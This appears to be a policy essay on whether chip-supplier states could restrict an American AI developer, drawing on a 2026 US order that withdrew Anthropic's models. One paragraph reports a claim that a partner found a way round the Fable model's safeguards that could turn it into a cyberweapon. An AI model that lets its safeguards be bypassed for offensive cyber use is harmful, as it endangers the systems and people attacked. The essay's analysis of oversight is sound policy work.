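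The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that they were off by midnight. By contrast, if Taiwan had ordered TSMC that evening to withhold chips from a developer, deliveries would have continued for about two months, and the developer's existing models would have kept running.

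The department used an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something other companies may still do freely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). None of the four supplier states has used a comparable power against an AI developer.

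The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, so some observers suspected that it held a grudge against the company.

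On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the order. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models and report malicious use. The models returned on 1 July. The department kept the right to restore the restrictions, much as it had kept a suspended ban on ZTE.

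Anthropic obeyed at once partly because defying an order from its own government could have led to prosecution. The company would have no such duty to obey Taiwan or the Netherlands. Those governments would have to make refusing more harmful to the company than complying, then wait for it to respond.

### What foreign denial could add

Foreign help would not let Washington stop a company much faster, but it might strengthen the legal basis for doing so. The June order relied on powers over exports, and it is doubtful that even these covered it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June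 to overturn the order.

American export law suits a model that a company trains and uses only in Virginia even less well. The government could bar foreign researchers from working on the model, which would slow the company down, but American staff could continue. Supplier states export the chips, so they could restrict the training itself, even where an American official might have no clear power to do so.

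American consent would remove most of the obstacles a supplier state faces, above all the risk of retaliation. Taiwan's economics ministry could say it was following a friendly country, as it usually does when it adds names to its list. American officials could also ask the cloud companies which servers the developer was renting. But if they could get that information, they could probably also persuade the companies to stop renting to the developer, and a foreign cut-off would add little.

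Joint action by supplier states could make a restriction last longer. The June order ended after 18 days of talks between Anthropic and one government. If Taiwan and South Korea had promised to withhold custom chips until independent inspectors were satisfied, the company could not have restored its supply by satisfying the US government alone. The inspectors would need clear terms, because a company that remained cut off after satisfying the US government would have less reason to comply with anyone.

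A US government might also want to act but be unable to, if a court overturned an order like the one in June or Congress refused to pass a new law. The administration's current system for checking new models relies on a framework that the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes as voluntary in name only. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. If the courts took those tools away, developers might be free to refuse.

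American officials could privately encourage a supplier state to act against the company and then publicly blame the supplier state, much as Dutch ministers could blame Washington for the limits on ASML. But the supplier state would be relying on a private assurance. The company's investors could still ask the US Trade Representative to retaliate against that state, as Coupang's investors did with South Korea, and a president who had not approved the arrangement might agree.

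Foreign denial would be a slow substitute in any case, and it could not withdraw a model that was already in use.

### If the company has captured its government

Supplier states would have the strongest reason to act if the company had captured the US government, so that officials protected it even when they had evidence of danger. They would also face the most retaliation in that case. If retaliation were certain, a state acting alone would lose 65 to gain 20, while four states that shared the damage would break even. If the captured government raised the total damage to 150, each of the four would lose 42.5 for the same gain, and the coalition's threat would no longer be credible.

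The result changes if the supplier states fear something much worse. With a gain of 100, even a state acting alone would accept a certain loss of 65. So whether a coalition holds together against a hostile US government depends mostly on how dangerous its members think the company's work is. A government that joined only to please its partners would leave as soon as it was offered lower tariffs.

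Capture is also hard to prove. A foreign government might call any American decision it disliked a sign of capture, and the relationship between a government and a company can change quickly. Within a few months in 2026, American officials blacklisted Anthropic, approved one of its models, had the model withdrawn and let it return. The supplier states would have a better case if an American agency had found a model dangerous and the White House had ignored the finding. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. A captured government could stop the center from publishing them, so the supplier states would need evidence of their own.

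A captured government would not help identify the chips the company rents, and it might order cloud providers to keep serving the company. Taiwan and South Korea could still refuse to make the company's custom chips, but to stop the rest of its new chip supply they would have to embargo much of American AI.
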